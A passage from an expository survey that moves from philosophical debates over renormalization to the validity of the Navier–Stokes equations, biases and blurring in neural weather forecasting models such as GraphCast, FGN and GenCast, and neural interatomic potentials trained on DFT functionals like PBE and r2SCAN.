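Williams relies on the renormalization group, a method for calculating how a theory's constants must change to keep its low-energy predictions the same when a physicist lowers the highest energy the theory includes. According to the usual account, this method also explains why the successful theories of particle physics are renormalizable when most conceivable ones are not. The non-renormalizable terms become tiny at low energies, whatever happens at very high ones.

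Ruetsche, in *A Problem of Scale*, doubts this explanation. To compare constants that have different units, physicists multiply each one by a power of the highest energy included. As they lower that energy, the multiplied constants for non-renormalizable terms shrink. But a fixed energy would cancel the units just as well, and then this shrinking would disappear. Ruetsche suspects that the explanation depends on a choice made for convenience. She also objects that it leads us to expect effective theories to be renormalizable, when Fermi's is a standard example of one that isn't.

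The objection about units is a good reason not to treat the shrinking constants as a physical process, but the effects still shrink. Even if G stays fixed, predictions contain G × E², which falls as the energy falls. Fermi's theory is also less of an exception than it seems. Its non-renormalizable term is tiny at low energies, and is noticeable only because no larger term lets the neutron decay. Ruetsche does not deny that such theories are useful.

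An earlier worry of Ruetsche's is harder to answer. As *Challenges to Effective Realism* summarises it, the renormalization group shows that low-energy physics is insensitive to changes within a certain space of possible theories, but the true theory might lie outside that space. The history of beta decay supports this worry to some extent, since until 1957 physicists considered too few possible terms.

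Antoniou and Thébault raise a different problem. They call an idealization controlled if scientists can explain why its effect is negligible. For a pendulum swinging through a small angle, replacing the sine of the angle with the angle itself is controlled, because scientists can calculate the error. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles, gives its predictions as a series of corrections, and physicists add up only the first few. For one property of the electron they have calculated five, the last of which required 12,672 diagrams, and the result agrees very closely with experiment. But physicists have good reason to think the complete series does not settle on a value, and nobody has shown from within the theory why stopping early works so well.

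Antoniou and Thébault regard this as a problem for philosophers' definitions, not a reason to distrust the theory. If a theory counts as successful only when its predictions follow from it through controlled steps, then one of the best-tested theories in science is not successful, which they consider absurd. They would rather allow a different theory to supply the missing control, as the theory of the W does for Fermi's theory by providing the errors in the table. For quantum electrodynamics, they suggest that part of the control might come from a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists do not yet have.

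## Weather forecasts: processes smaller than the grid and networks trained on averages

Weather forecasters treat air as continuous, as engineers do with steel, and lose almost no accuracy by ignoring its molecules. Clouds and gusts are a much bigger problem, because they are too small for a global model's grid to represent but still affect the weather on it. Neural networks now outperform the traditional programs on many measures without explicit formulas for clouds or gusts. The networks' weaknesses come largely from the training data and loss function that developers choose.

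### When air counts as continuous

A molecule of air near the ground travels about 70 nanometres on average before it hits another. To judge whether they can ignore individual molecules, physicists divide this distance, the mean free path, by the size of the object or region they are studying to get the Knudsen number. When this number is small, molecules collide so often within the region that a single density, temperature and velocity at each point describe them well. For a raindrop 2 mm across, the number is about 0.00004. For a soot particle 70 nm wide, it is 1, and the usual formulas for air resistance fail. The mean free path also grows as the air thins. About 100 km up, it exceeds 10 cm, which is too long for those formulas to work even for a satellite a metre wide.

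The Navier–Stokes equations are the standard description of a continuous fluid. They apply Newton's second law to small parcels of fluid and include viscosity, the fluid's internal friction. The simplest version assumes that the density never changes. In *Dissipation-Range Fluid Turbulence and Thermal Noise*, Eyink, Bandak and colleagues (2021) note that mathematicians have derived this version from the behaviour of colliding molecules, provided that the Knudsen number and the Mach number are both small. The Knudsen number is the average distance a molecule travels between collisions divided by the length scale of the flow, and the Mach number is the speed of the flow divided by the speed of sound. In moving air, the density changes by a fraction equal to roughly half the square of the Mach number, which is 0.5% at 34 m/s, about the wind speed at which a storm becomes a hurricane, and 4%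 at 100 m/s.

Random molecular motion imposes another limit, at a surprisingly large size. The average velocity of the air in a cube of side ℓ jitters by about

√(kT/(ρℓ³)),

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and ρ is the density. At room temperature, this is about 2 micrometres per second for a cube 1 mm wide and 6 cm per second for a cube a thousand times narrower. The smallest eddies in the atmosphere are around a millimetre across, because viscosity quickly smooths out anything smaller. Eyink and colleagues calculate that the jitter takes over at about this size, thousands of times longer than the mean free path. Their evidence is theoretical, backed by a simplified simulation, since no instrument can yet measure such small motions accurately enough. *Onsager's "Ideal Turbulence" Theory* (2024) concludes that the Navier–Stokes equations are only a reasonably accurate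 model of turbulence down to the size of the smallest eddies. For a forecaster whose grid boxes are kilometres wide, that is more than enough.

### Infinite speeds in the equations

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published in September, presents a proof by a system of AI agents that the constant-density equations can produce infinite speeds within a finite time. The fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force acts on it. A vortex forms and spirals inwards, getting thinner and faster. Its energy stays finite because the fast region shrinks. (If a region becomes ten times smaller in every direction, it has a thousandth of the volume, so even at ten times the speed it contains only a tenth of the energy.)

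In November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, proved that the speed can become infinite without any outside force. They built an approximate solution numerically and then rigorously converted it into an exact one, as Tao (2026) outlines in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Both the September and the November proofs have computer-checked versions.

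These results concern the equations, and no real fluid can move infinitely fast. A real vortex that began like the one in the proof would stop following the equations while its speed was still finite. In air, the assumption of constant density would already be wrong by several per cent at 100 m/s, and if the vortex kept shrinking, its width would eventually approach the mean free path of the air molecules. Similarly, the errors in Fermi's theory of beta decay are already large at the energies where its predicted probabilities exceed one.

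OpenAI adds that continuing past the breakdown would require tracking each particle individually. However, equations that allow the density to change could be used first, as long as the vortex is much wider than 70 nm.

Physicists already knew that the equations leave out molecules. Some mathematicians had expected infinite speeds to reveal a gap in the physics. Buckmaster told Quanta Magazine years earlier that the equations might not be "capturing all the effects of the real fluid", and Kerr and Oliver wrote that if singularities form, the description of small-scale flow must lack essential physics. The proofs show that viscosity does not always keep a flow within the range where the equations are valid. A flow can start out smooth and slow, well inside that range, and leave it later, so checking the starting conditions is not enough.

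The proofs change little for forecasting. Cook points out in *Navier-Stokes in the news* that computers have solved the equations numerically for decades. They do so on a grid, which cannot represent a vortex thinner than its boxes. Quanta Magazine, in *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, also sees no immediate practical consequences.

### Clouds smaller than a grid box

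Forecasters cannot average over eddies as engineers average over the grains in steel, because the atmosphere has no scale separation, meaning no gap in size between large motions and small ones. Weather systems are thousands of kilometres across, clusters of storms hundreds, single thunderstorms about ten and fair-weather clouds about one, and the smallest eddies are about a millimetre across. Whatever the grid spacing, some features are slightly too small to resolve, and they behave much like the smallest features the grid does resolve.

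A finer grid cannot solve the problem completely. Filling the lowest 10 km of the atmosphere with cubes 1 mm wide would take about 5 × 10^27 of them, whereas a global grid with boxes 9 km wide and 137 layers has fewer than a billion.

A forecasting program that uses only the average conditions in each grid box can miss clouds. Suppose the relative humidity is 80% in one half of a box and 110% in the other. Cloud forms above 100%, so half the box is cloudy. But the average humidity is 95%, so the program would predict clear sky. It would then overestimate the sunlight reaching the ground and leave out the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses.

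Programmers therefore add a parametrization, a formula that approximates the overall effect of processes too small for the grid. In this example, it might use the average humidity in a box to estimate how much of the box is cloudy. The estimate cannot be exact, because boxes with the same average humidity can contain very different amounts of cloud.

Such formulas once came only from theory and field measurements, but a network can now learn them from a more detailed simulation. Brenowitz and Bretherton (2019), in *Spatially Extended Tests of a Neural Network Parametrization Trained by Coarse-graining*, started with a nearly global simulation with a grid spacing of 4 km. They averaged its output over boxes 160 km wide, each covering 1,600 of the original columns of air. Their network learned to predict the heating and moistening that a model with a 160 km grid could not calculate, using only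 the average conditions in the same column. A coarse simulation that included the network accurately forecast the weather in the training data.

#### Training inside the simulation

One way to train a parametrization is on matched snapshots, where the network learns to predict the small-scale effects at one moment from the coarse conditions at that moment. But in a forecast, its outputs help determine its next inputs. If it made the air 0.01 °C too warm in every hourly step, the loss on snapshots would hardly change, but the error would reach 2.4 °C after ten days unless something counteracted it. The network's own errors would also cause a distribution shift, because its inputs would describe warmer air than in its training data.

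*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) describes Google's NeuralGCM, which avoids this problem by training the parametrization inside the running simulation. Conventional equations move the air around the grid, and a network adds the effects of small processes in each column. The developers run the combined program forward, compare its forecast with the actual weather, and work backwards through all the steps to calculate how each adjustable number contributed to the error. Training therefore penalizes errors that build up over many steps, even if each step looks almost perfect.

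*Machine Learning for the Physics of Climate* (2024) describes the drawbacks of this method. The simulation has to run many times during training and can become unstable. Networks trained this way also extrapolate poorly, which is a serious limitation for anyone studying a climate warmer than the one in the training data.

### ERA5 as a training target

Other networks replace the whole forecasting program, including its equations. Most of them learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Observations don't cover every height above every point on Earth, so the centre filled the gaps by running a physics-based model and repeatedly adjusting it to fit the available observations. The result is a consistent record on a grid of about 30 km.

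*Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical example, Google DeepMind's GraphCast. GraphCast takes two successive states of the atmosphere and predicts the next one, six hours later. Each prediction contains 83 numbers for each of about a million points on the map, or about 86 million in total. They cover temperature, wind, humidity and other quantities at 13 levels and at the surface. For a longer forecast, GraphCast uses its own predictions as the next inputs.

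ERA5 underestimates the highest winds in tropical cyclones (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*), and its grid smooths out the temperature differences between mountains and valleys. More training on ERA5 will not remove these errors from a network's forecasts, because a network that matched ERA5 perfectly would reproduce them. Similarly, a network trained on rain gauges learns how much rain the gauges catch, rather than how much falls.

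Developers sometimes finish the training on a second dataset, the starting states of HRES, the centre's high-resolution, physics-based forecast, which uses a grid of about 9 km. Each starting state is the centre's best estimate of the weather when the run begins. These states contain finer detail than ERA5, but they cover fewer years and, like ERA5, come partly from a model.

### Rain that never falls

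The loss function can produce further errors, even with perfect data. Suppose a storm will drop 10 mm of rain in one of two neighbouring grid boxes, each equally likely, and the available data are not enough to predict which. A forecast that puts all the rain in one box is right half the time. Otherwise it is wrong by 10 mm in both boxes, and the squared errors add up to 200, so its expected squared error is 100.

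Suppose a storm will drop 10 mm of rain in one of two grid boxes, with equal probability. A forecast of 5 mm in each box is always wrong by 5 mm in both, so its total squared error is 25 + 25 = 50. No other forecast has a lower expected squared error, so a network trained on that loss will learn to predict 5 mm in each box, although that never happens. A forecast that puts the storm in the wrong box is penalized both where the storm was predicted and where it occurred, which meteorologists call the double penalty.

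The blurred forecast gets the total rainfall right, but if the drains in each box overflow at 8 mm, it will never predict a flood.

Subich and colleagues give a more general version. Measure the weather's departures from normal in units of their standard deviation, a measure of their typical size. If the forecast's departures have a standard deviation of σ and their correlation with the real ones is ρ, the expected squared error is

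σ² + 1 − 2σρ.

For a given correlation ρ between predicted and real departures from average, the mean squared error is lowest when σ, the size of the predicted departures relative to the real ones, equals ρ. If the best available forecast has a correlation of 0.6, a network can reduce its loss by shrinking every predicted departure to 60% of a realistic size. Training shrinks small features most because they are harder to predict than large ones. Subich and colleagues observed this while GraphCast was training. For features about 400 km across, the strength of the predicted variation closely followed its correlation with the real weather.

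GraphCast's grid points are less than 30 km apart, but in its five-day forecasts only features with a wavelength above about 1,250 km kept at least three quarters of their energy. It still predicted hurricane tracks well, because winds on a scale of thousands of kilometres steer the storms. The hurricanes themselves are much smaller, and GraphCast's forecasts made them too weak.

#### A loss that treats each scale separately

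To remove the reward for blurring, Subich and colleagues split the forecast and the real weather into patterns of different sizes. For each size, the squared error is

(a − b)² + 2ab(1 − c),

where a is the strength of the variation in the forecast, b is its real strength and c is the correlation between the two. A network that cannot improve c can still reduce the second term by lowering a. The new loss replaces ab with a² or b², whichever is larger, so lowering a below b no longer helps. With b = 1 and c = 0.6, the two losses rank the same forecasts differently:

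| Strength of the variation in the forecast | Squared error | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic (a = 1) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Shrunk to 60% (a = 0.6) | 0.64 | 0.96 |

Subich and colleagues trained GraphCast a little further with the new loss. This took about 26 days on one graphics processor, compared with about a year to train a network of this size from scratch. The smallest wavelength with realistic variation fell from 1,250 km to about 160 km. For Hurricane Ian in 2022, both versions predicted the position to within about 125 km five days ahead, but the original predicted an unrealistically weak storm. Across that summer's tropical cyclones, the new version predicted positions as accurately as the original, and its storms were as strong as those in the HRES data.

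The new loss makes the detail realistic without making it predictable. In the two-box example, it favours putting all 10 mm in one box, which is the wrong box half the time. In long forecasts, the retrained GraphCast produced too much variation at the smallest scales. Subich and colleagues write that anyone who mentions effective resolution should ask "effective at what?" A single realistic forecast is useful as the input to a flood simulation, for example, but the blurred forecast still has the smaller average error.

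#### Many forecasts instead of one

A forecaster can also avoid the choice by issuing many forecasts, called an ensemble. Half of its members might put the 10 mm in one box and half in the other. The average is still 5 mm in each, but the ensemble also shows that each box has a 50% chance of flooding.

Weather centres have long made ensembles by running a physics-based model from slightly different starting states. Google DeepMind's GenCast makes them by diffusion, which turns random noise into a plausible state of the atmosphere in many small steps. Each step relies on squared error, so at first, when the picture is nearly all noise, the best guess is still the blurred one, with 5 mm in each box. But the remaining noise makes one box slightly more likely to hold the rain, and later steps build on that until all the rain is there. Starting from different noise produces a different ensemble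 member.

FGN, a later network from the same company, learns from a loss that scores the ensemble directly, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It is the average distance between the members and the real outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of members. In either box, an ensemble with half its members at 0 mm and half at 10 mm scores 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. An ensemble with every member at 5 mm scores 5, and one that puts the rain in the same box in every member also scores 5 on average. Lower scores are better, so the loss favors the ensemble split between 0 and 10 mm.

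This loss scores each place and each variable separately, so it can miss errors in how they vary together. If the members divide equally among rain in the first box, rain in the second, rain in both and rain in neither, every box still scores 2.5, even though half the members have the wrong total. Chalumeau and colleagues looked for this kind of error in FGN's tropical cyclones, where strong winds should go with low pressure. The loss didn't enforce this link, but once they had allowed for winds and pressures that were too weak overall, FGN reproduced the way wind and pressure vary together in the HRES data.

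### Storms missing from the training data

A network might underestimate a severe storm because its training data contained none, as well as because of blurring. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by removing strong storms from the training data of a network called FourCastNet.

They measured a storm's strength by its lowest air pressure at sea level, which is lower in stronger storms. From the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015, they removed every sample with a pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics, a threshold that roughly corresponds to storms of Category 3 and above. This removed a quarter of the data. For comparison, they trained other versions on all the data, on data missing a random quarter but none of the strong storms, and on data missing the strong storms of a single ocean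 basin. They trained each version five times, for 25 networks in total.

Sun and colleagues tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, which in ERA5 corresponds to a pressure below about 970 hectopascals. (Real Category 5 storms usually have much lower pressures, but they appear weaker in ERA5 because its grid is coarse.) The networks trained on strong storms forecast these fairly well, though somewhat too weak. The networks trained without strong storms forecast pressures that barely went below 980 hectopascals. Even when the forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken, and nothing in their output showed that the forecast was unreliable.

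The usual tests would not have revealed the problem. The networks trained without strong storms forecast everyday global weather, weak cyclones and even the tracks of the Category 5 storms about as well as the others did. Strong storms are so rare that failing on all of them hardly affects an average.

The networks could, however, learn from strong storms in other regions. Versions trained without the strong tropical cyclones of just the western Pacific or just the North Atlantic forecast such storms there much better than the version trained without any. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressures did not help, probably because they get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses rather than from condensing water vapour, as tropical cyclones do. A forecaster judging whether a network can predict an unprecedented event should therefore check whether the training data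 contain events with the same mechanism, wherever they happened.

*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) compared Huawei's network Pangu-Weather with physics-based models on storms from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted the storms' tracks better overall, but did worse on the rare typhoons that turned suddenly, such as Khanun in 2023.

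### Record-breaking weather

Sun and colleagues created their gap in the data artificially. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues looked for real events outside the range of the training data in their paper *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026, first released in 2025). They counted a record whenever the temperature or wind at a grid point went beyond every ERA5 value for that place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. They left out rain because ERA5's rainfall data have large regional biases.

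Across all the data for 2020, GraphCast and another network, Fuxi, predicted temperature better than HRES at most forecast lengths, and those two and Pangu-Weather predicted wind better. For record-breaking weather, HRES beat all three almost every time. The networks' errors grew nearly in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if each place had a soft upper limit on its temperature. HRES had no such limit for cold, and only a mild tendency to underestimate heat and wind. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the networks cannot extrapolate reliably.

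#### Were the forecasts comparable?

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the comparison was unfair. The three networks each give a single forecast and learned to predict an average, whereas HRES simulates one way the weather could develop. An average is less extreme than many of the outcomes it summarises, so it tends to underestimate records.

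Shrinking a forecast's departures from normal can reduce its overall squared error but make it less accurate on extreme days, even though the information it contains stays the same. For example, if a forecast varies as much as the real weather and has a correlation of 0.6 with it, shrinking its departures to 60% of their size reduces its mean squared error from 0.80 to 0.64. But on days when the temperature is three standard deviations above normal, its typical error rises from about 1.4 standard deviations to about 2.0, assuming that the departures follow a normal distribution.

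Blurring may not explain the whole gap. Zhang and colleagues also varied the threshold at which a forecast counts as predicting a record, and compared how many real records each model predicted at the same proportion of false alarms. Lowering the threshold could largely correct for forecasts that only underestimated extremes, but HRES still did better than GraphCast. It also did better when they selected cases in which the forecast, rather than the real weather, broke a record. Wessel and colleagues argue that much of the networks' apparent weakness comes from the design of the comparison, but their results do not rule out that the networks extrapolate poorly.

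For a fairer comparison, Wessel and colleagues tested ensembles from the operational versions of GenCast and FGN against the European centre's physics-based ensemble, using 2022 temperatures over land. They scored each forecast by the squared difference between its probability of a record and the outcome (1 if a record was set, 0 if not). Three days ahead, FGN's error was 24% lower than the physics-based ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% lower. Depending on the forecast length, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for FGN and 11% to 21% for GenCast.

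Part of this advantage arises because the members of the physics-based ensemble are too similar to one another and often too cool. Weather services routinely adjust for such errors with statistics from past forecasts. After a simple adjustment, the ensemble missed only 9% to 16% of records, about the same as the networks. Its error on the probability score fell by only 14%, because it now predicted too many records.

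The networks' success is consistent with Sun and colleagues' findings. Most places that set a heat record in 2022 probably had weather patterns that the training data included from other places, whereas Sun and colleagues removed a whole class of storm from their training data. The networks' results also cover only one year and one variable, and the centre has since given its ensemble a finer grid.

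#### Which records really happened?

The results also depend on which dataset is treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the starting states of HRES. Only 317,268 appeared in both, about half of ERA5's total, though many of the others were close to each other in place and time. The differences between the datasets matter much less for everyday temperatures.

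Wessel and colleagues compared a physics-based ensemble with GenCast and FGN, two networks whose final training was on HRES data. Both networks clearly beat the ensemble when the forecasts were scored against HRES data, but against ERA5 the result varied with the time of day and the measure. An older GenCast trained only on ERA5 ranked first against ERA5 and last against HRES, because each network had learned the peculiarities of its own training target.

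Thermometers provide a better test, although both datasets also draw on their readings. At 5,778 weather stations, FGN's error on the probability of a record was 10% lower than the physics-based ensemble's three days ahead and 19% lower twelve hours later. GenCast's was 7% and 16% lower. All the ensembles looked worse against thermometers than against the datasets. The networks missed about half of the stations' records entirely, and the physics-based ensemble missed more than 60%. Each grid box is almost 30 km wide and has a single temperature, so it can easily miss the heat at a particular station.

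#### Tropical cyclones: the track and the wind

Chalumeau and colleagues found a more mixed result for tropical cyclones. They tested networks on 178 storms that reached hurricane strength. To score the tracks, they turned the positions in each ensemble into a probability map and checked the probability at the storm's real position. In 2025, FGN scored better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare, and GenCast for 78%. FGN also placed the areas of strongest wind more accurately.

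But both networks underestimated the peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the HRES data. Averaging cannot be the main cause, because Chalumeau and colleagues took the highest wind in each member before averaging over the ensemble. They suspect that ERA5, in which the winds are even weaker than in the networks' forecasts, still influenced the networks after their final training on HRES data. An emergency planner would therefore do better with FGN when deciding which stretch of coast to evacuate, but would need to allow for its underestimated peak winds when judging whether roofs will hold.

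## Simulated atoms: which approximation a neural network should learn to reproduce

Neural networks that simulate atoms learn from a physical theory that is itself an approximation, just as weather networks learn from ERA5. The best networks now reproduce the theory so closely that, for some tasks, the theory's errors against experiment are several times larger than the networks' errors in reproducing it. Some developers have therefore switched to a different theory to generate their training data, so that their networks predict experiments better.

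### From electrons to a network

Quantum mechanics describes the forces between atoms extremely well, but for most materials nobody can solve its equations exactly. The solution is a wave function, which depends on the positions of all the electrons at once. Storing it on a coarse grid with 10 points in each direction takes 1,000 numbers for one electron and 10^30 for the ten electrons in a water molecule.

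Density functional theory (DFT) replaces the wave function with the electron density, the amount of electron charge at each point. For water on the same grid, the density is only 1,000 numbers. In the 1960s, Walter Kohn and two colleagues proved that the density determines a material's lowest energy and turned this into a practical method. But part of the energy comes from the way electrons avoid one another, and nobody has a usable exact formula for that part, so physicists have to choose an approximate one, called a functional.

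The PBE functional, published in 1996, is the usual choice for solids. It uses the density at each point and how steeply the density changes there. A newer functional, r2SCAN, also uses the electrons' kinetic energy at each point. It usually agrees better with experiment than PBE does, but takes about four times as long to compute.

Even PBE is too slow for many simulations. Its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, so ten times as many atoms take about 1,000 times as long. A simulation of moving atoms also has to recalculate the forces about every femtosecond, a millionth of a nanosecond. A network trained on DFT results needs only about ten times as long for ten times as many atoms. *Technical Note on Matlantis PFP v9* (Shintani, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) describes one such network, PFP, which calculates the forces on 12,288 atoms of water in 0.41 seconds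 on a single graphics processor. At that speed, simulating a nanosecond takes about five days.

These networks calculate the total energy as a sum of contributions from the individual atoms,

E = E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ,

where each contribution depends on the types and positions of the atoms nearby. The force on an atom is the rate at which E falls as the atom moves, so if we picture the energy as a landscape, the forces are its slopes. Developers train the network to match the energies and forces that DFT gives for many arrangements of atoms. Unless they also use experimental measurements, the network learns the functional's errors too.

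### Matching PBE or matching experiment

Shinagawa, Takamoto and colleagues (2026) argue in *Matlantis-PFP v8*, an account of the previous version of PFP, that this has become the main limit on such networks. Their example is formation energy, the change in energy when a compound forms from its elements. PBE's values typically differ from measurements by 50 to 200 meV per atom, while recent networks differ from PBE by only tens of meV. (A meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt, and typical thermal energy at room temperature is about 26 meV.)

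Suppose PBE's error is 160 meV and a network's error in imitating PBE is 30 meV. If the two errors are independent, the total is about

√(160² + 30²) ≈ 163 meV.

Reproducing PBE perfectly would reduce the network's total error only to 160 meV. Switching to a functional with an error of 80 meV would reduce it to about 85 meV, even if the network reproduced the new functional no more accurately than it reproduced PBE.

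Shinagawa and colleagues therefore calculated energies and forces for 3 million structures with r2SCAN. They added these to 60 million structures they had already calculated with PBE, and to some smaller and auxiliary datasets. On 1,100 crystals with measured formation energies, PFP's average error was 162 meV per atom when reproducing PBE and 80 when reproducing r2SCAN. DFT calculations with r2SCAN also had an error of 80, so on this test the network was as accurate as the theory it was trained on. Empirical corrections reduced the PBE version's error only to 121.

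They also calculated the melting points of 13 materials by simulating about 1,000 atoms, with solid and liquid side by side. Such simulations take too long to run routinely with DFT. The average error was 279 K with PBE as the target and 133 K with r2SCAN. For silicon, which melts at 1,687 K, the PBE version gave 1,421 K and the r2SCAN version gave 1,859 K.

Gold and platinum account for more than half of the remaining error. Both versions of PFP put gold's melting point at about 830 K instead of 1,338 K, and platinum's at about 1,570 K instead of 2,045 K. A different network trained on PBE gave 972 K for gold, which suggests that much of the error comes from PBE and the rest from PFP's imperfect imitation of it. For platinum, a DFT calculation with a functional of the same type as PBE came close to the real melting point, so Shinagawa and colleagues attribute the error to PFP's imperfect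 imitation alone. Without these two metals, the average errors would be roughly 240 K and 70 K.

Most of the researchers work for Preferred Networks, the Japanese company that developed PFP, and customers pay to use it through a service called Matlantis. The company therefore has an interest in showing that its choice of functional matters. The sample of 13 melting points is also small. Still, the formation energies come from independent measurements, and the paper reports the failures on gold and platinum.

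#### A better functional is not better at everything

In November 2026, the company released a new version of PFP with twice as much r2SCAN data. Shintani and colleagues tested how strongly it predicts that molecules and atoms stick to metal surfaces, which matters for designing catalysts. The table shows average errors in meV, compared with experiment:

| Method | Strong chemical bonds (23 cases) | Weak attraction (13 cases) |
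|---|---|---|
| DFT with PBE | 254 | 472 |
| PFP imitating r2SCAN | 361 | 342 |
| The same, with a correction for weak long-range attraction | 465 | 186 |

PFP's r2SCAN version is better than PBE for weak attraction and worse for chemical bonds, which it makes too strong in all 23 cases. The correction adds more attraction everywhere, so it helps in one column and does harm in the other. (The first row comes from DFT itself and the others from a network, so imperfect imitation may explain part of the difference.)

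An older, cruder functional can be more accurate for a particular property. For the energy needed to create a metal surface, Shinagawa and colleagues quote an average error of 0.43 joules per square metre for PBE and 0.15 for the local density approximation, which uses only the electron density at each point. The local density approximation does well here because two of its errors happen to cancel, and it is generally worse than PBE for molecules and crystals. An engineer interested only in these surfaces might reasonably use it, but it would be a poor training target for a general-purpose network.

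A functional's errors can also cancel in comparisons between similar structures. If PBE's energies for two arrangements of the same atoms are both off by 100 meV in the same direction, PBE still predicts correctly which one is more stable. A network that imitates PBE with random errors of 20 meV may get the order wrong. Closer imitation of PBE is therefore still worthwhile for some comparisons, even when it hardly improves formation energies.

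### Two answers for the same atoms

Combining data from two functionals creates a problem because the same arrangement of atoms then has two correct answers. Suppose one functional gives a structure an energy of 1.00 and the other gives 1.20, and the training data contain 20 examples from the first for every one from the second. The earlier version of PFP had this ratio of PBE to r2SCAN structures. A network that minimizes squared error would predict the weighted average, about 1.01, so the r2SCAN data would have almost no effect.

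Shinagawa and colleagues avoid this by labelling each example with the functional that produced it. The network can then learn both answers, and its users choose which functional it should imitate. It can also apply what it learns from one dataset to another. One of the datasets used to train an early version of PFP covered molecules and contained no lithium or sodium. PFP still gave physically reasonable results for those metals when imitating the functional used for the molecules, because it had learned about the metals from other data.

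Many other networks learn from mixed data without labels. The Materials Project, a public database of calculated materials, adds a correction called Hubbard U to PBE for oxides and fluorides of certain metals, including iron and manganese, but not for alloys of the same metals. *A Foundational Potential Energy Surface Dataset for Materials* (Kaplan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the project later adjusts the energies to make the two kinds of calculation comparable, but does not adjust the forces. A network trained on both could therefore learn an energy landscape with artificial bumps between the two kinds of material.

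These bumps may help explain why some elements are unusually difficult to model. Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation* that their best network's error in predicting the stability of new compounds averaged 19.7 meV per atom overall, but 27 to 48 meV per atom for compounds of vanadium, chromium, manganese and iron. They attribute the larger errors to both the inconsistent correction and the complicated bonding of these metals, but their test cannot separate the two effects.

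### Forces that are too weak

A training set can contain the wrong arrangements of atoms even if its labels are correct and all come from a single functional. Most of the Materials Project's calculations are meant to find the arrangement in which a crystal comes to rest, so they start from a guess, move the atoms in the direction of the forces and stop when the forces have almost vanished. The intermediate steps provide plenty of training data, but nearly all of them are close to a local energy minimum.

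Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, tested three networks trained on such data: M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0. They took 1,000 compounds missing from the training data, used a simulation at 1,000 K to move the atoms away from their resting positions, and compared each network's forces with DFT's. When a network's forces are plotted against DFT's, a slope of 1 means that they are right on average, and a lower slope means that they are too weak. For each network, the slope was below 1 in more than 90% of the compounds, so the energy it predicted generally changed too little as the atoms moved.

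This matters a great deal for batteries, in which ions have to hop over energy barriers between one resting place and the next. Deng and colleagues compared barriers for magnesium ions on 470 paths. The networks mostly underestimated them, with average errors of 0.30 eV for MACE-MP-0, 0.39 for CHGNet and 0.49 for M3GNet. The rate of hopping is roughly proportional to

exp(−B/kT),

where B is the height of the barrier, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Underestimating B by 0.30 eV makes ions hop about 100,000 times too often at room temperature, but only about 30 times too often at 1,000 K. The same error in the barrier could therefore be tolerable for a rough study of a furnace and useless for a study of a phone battery.

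#### A correction from one example

An error that is nearly always in the same direction is easier to correct than a random one. Deng and colleagues multiplied all of CHGNet's energies for one lithium compound, and therefore all the forces, by a single constant. They calculated the constant from one additional arrangement of the atoms, well away from equilibrium. This raised the slope from 0.859 to 0.965, removing three quarters of its shortfall from 1.

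However, the average force error fell by only 13%, from 0.190 to 0.166 eV per ångström (Å, a tenth of a nanometre). A constant can make forces stronger, but it cannot fix errors that vary from atom to atom. Retraining the whole network on ten arrangements reduced the error further, to 0.125 eV/Å. One example is therefore enough to correct most of the bias in one material, but a user who also needs accurate individual forces has to calculate more examples.

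Extra training on a single material remains useful with newer networks. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Phonon and Thermal Properties* (2026) reports that this training improved predictions of how crystals vibrate more than switching between general-purpose networks did.

#### How newer networks do

One remedy is to choose better training examples. Kaplan and colleagues built the MatPES dataset to train such networks. They simulated the materials in the Materials Project at 300 K, which produced 281 million snapshots, and used an automatic procedure to group similar ones together. From each group they kept only the structure with the fewest atoms, because it needed the least computation with DFT. After adding some structures at rest, they had about 505,000 to calculate. The calculations succeeded for about 435,000 of them with PBE and 388,000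 with r2SCAN.

Networks trained on MatPES largely avoided predicting forces that were too weak, and in many of the tests they matched or outperformed networks trained on far larger datasets. In one test, Kaplan and colleagues gradually heated 172 simulated battery materials. By 1,500 K, more than half of the simulations using a network trained on OMat24, a dataset of about 100 million structures, had failed because the material blew apart or lost atoms. Fewer than 10% had failed with the same kind of network trained on MatPES.

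Later results make the size of the dataset and of the network look more important. Kavanagh and colleagues trained two families of networks, NequIP and Allegro, either on the Materials Project alone or on a combination of datasets with about 113 million structures, most of them from OMat24. They then compared the strength of the predicted forces with DFT's for atoms far from rest:

| Family | Small network, combined data | Large network, combined data | Large network, Materials Project only |
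|---|---|---|---|
| NequIP | 86.1% | 97.3% | 96.7% |
| Allegro | 95.3% | 96.9% | 92.8% |

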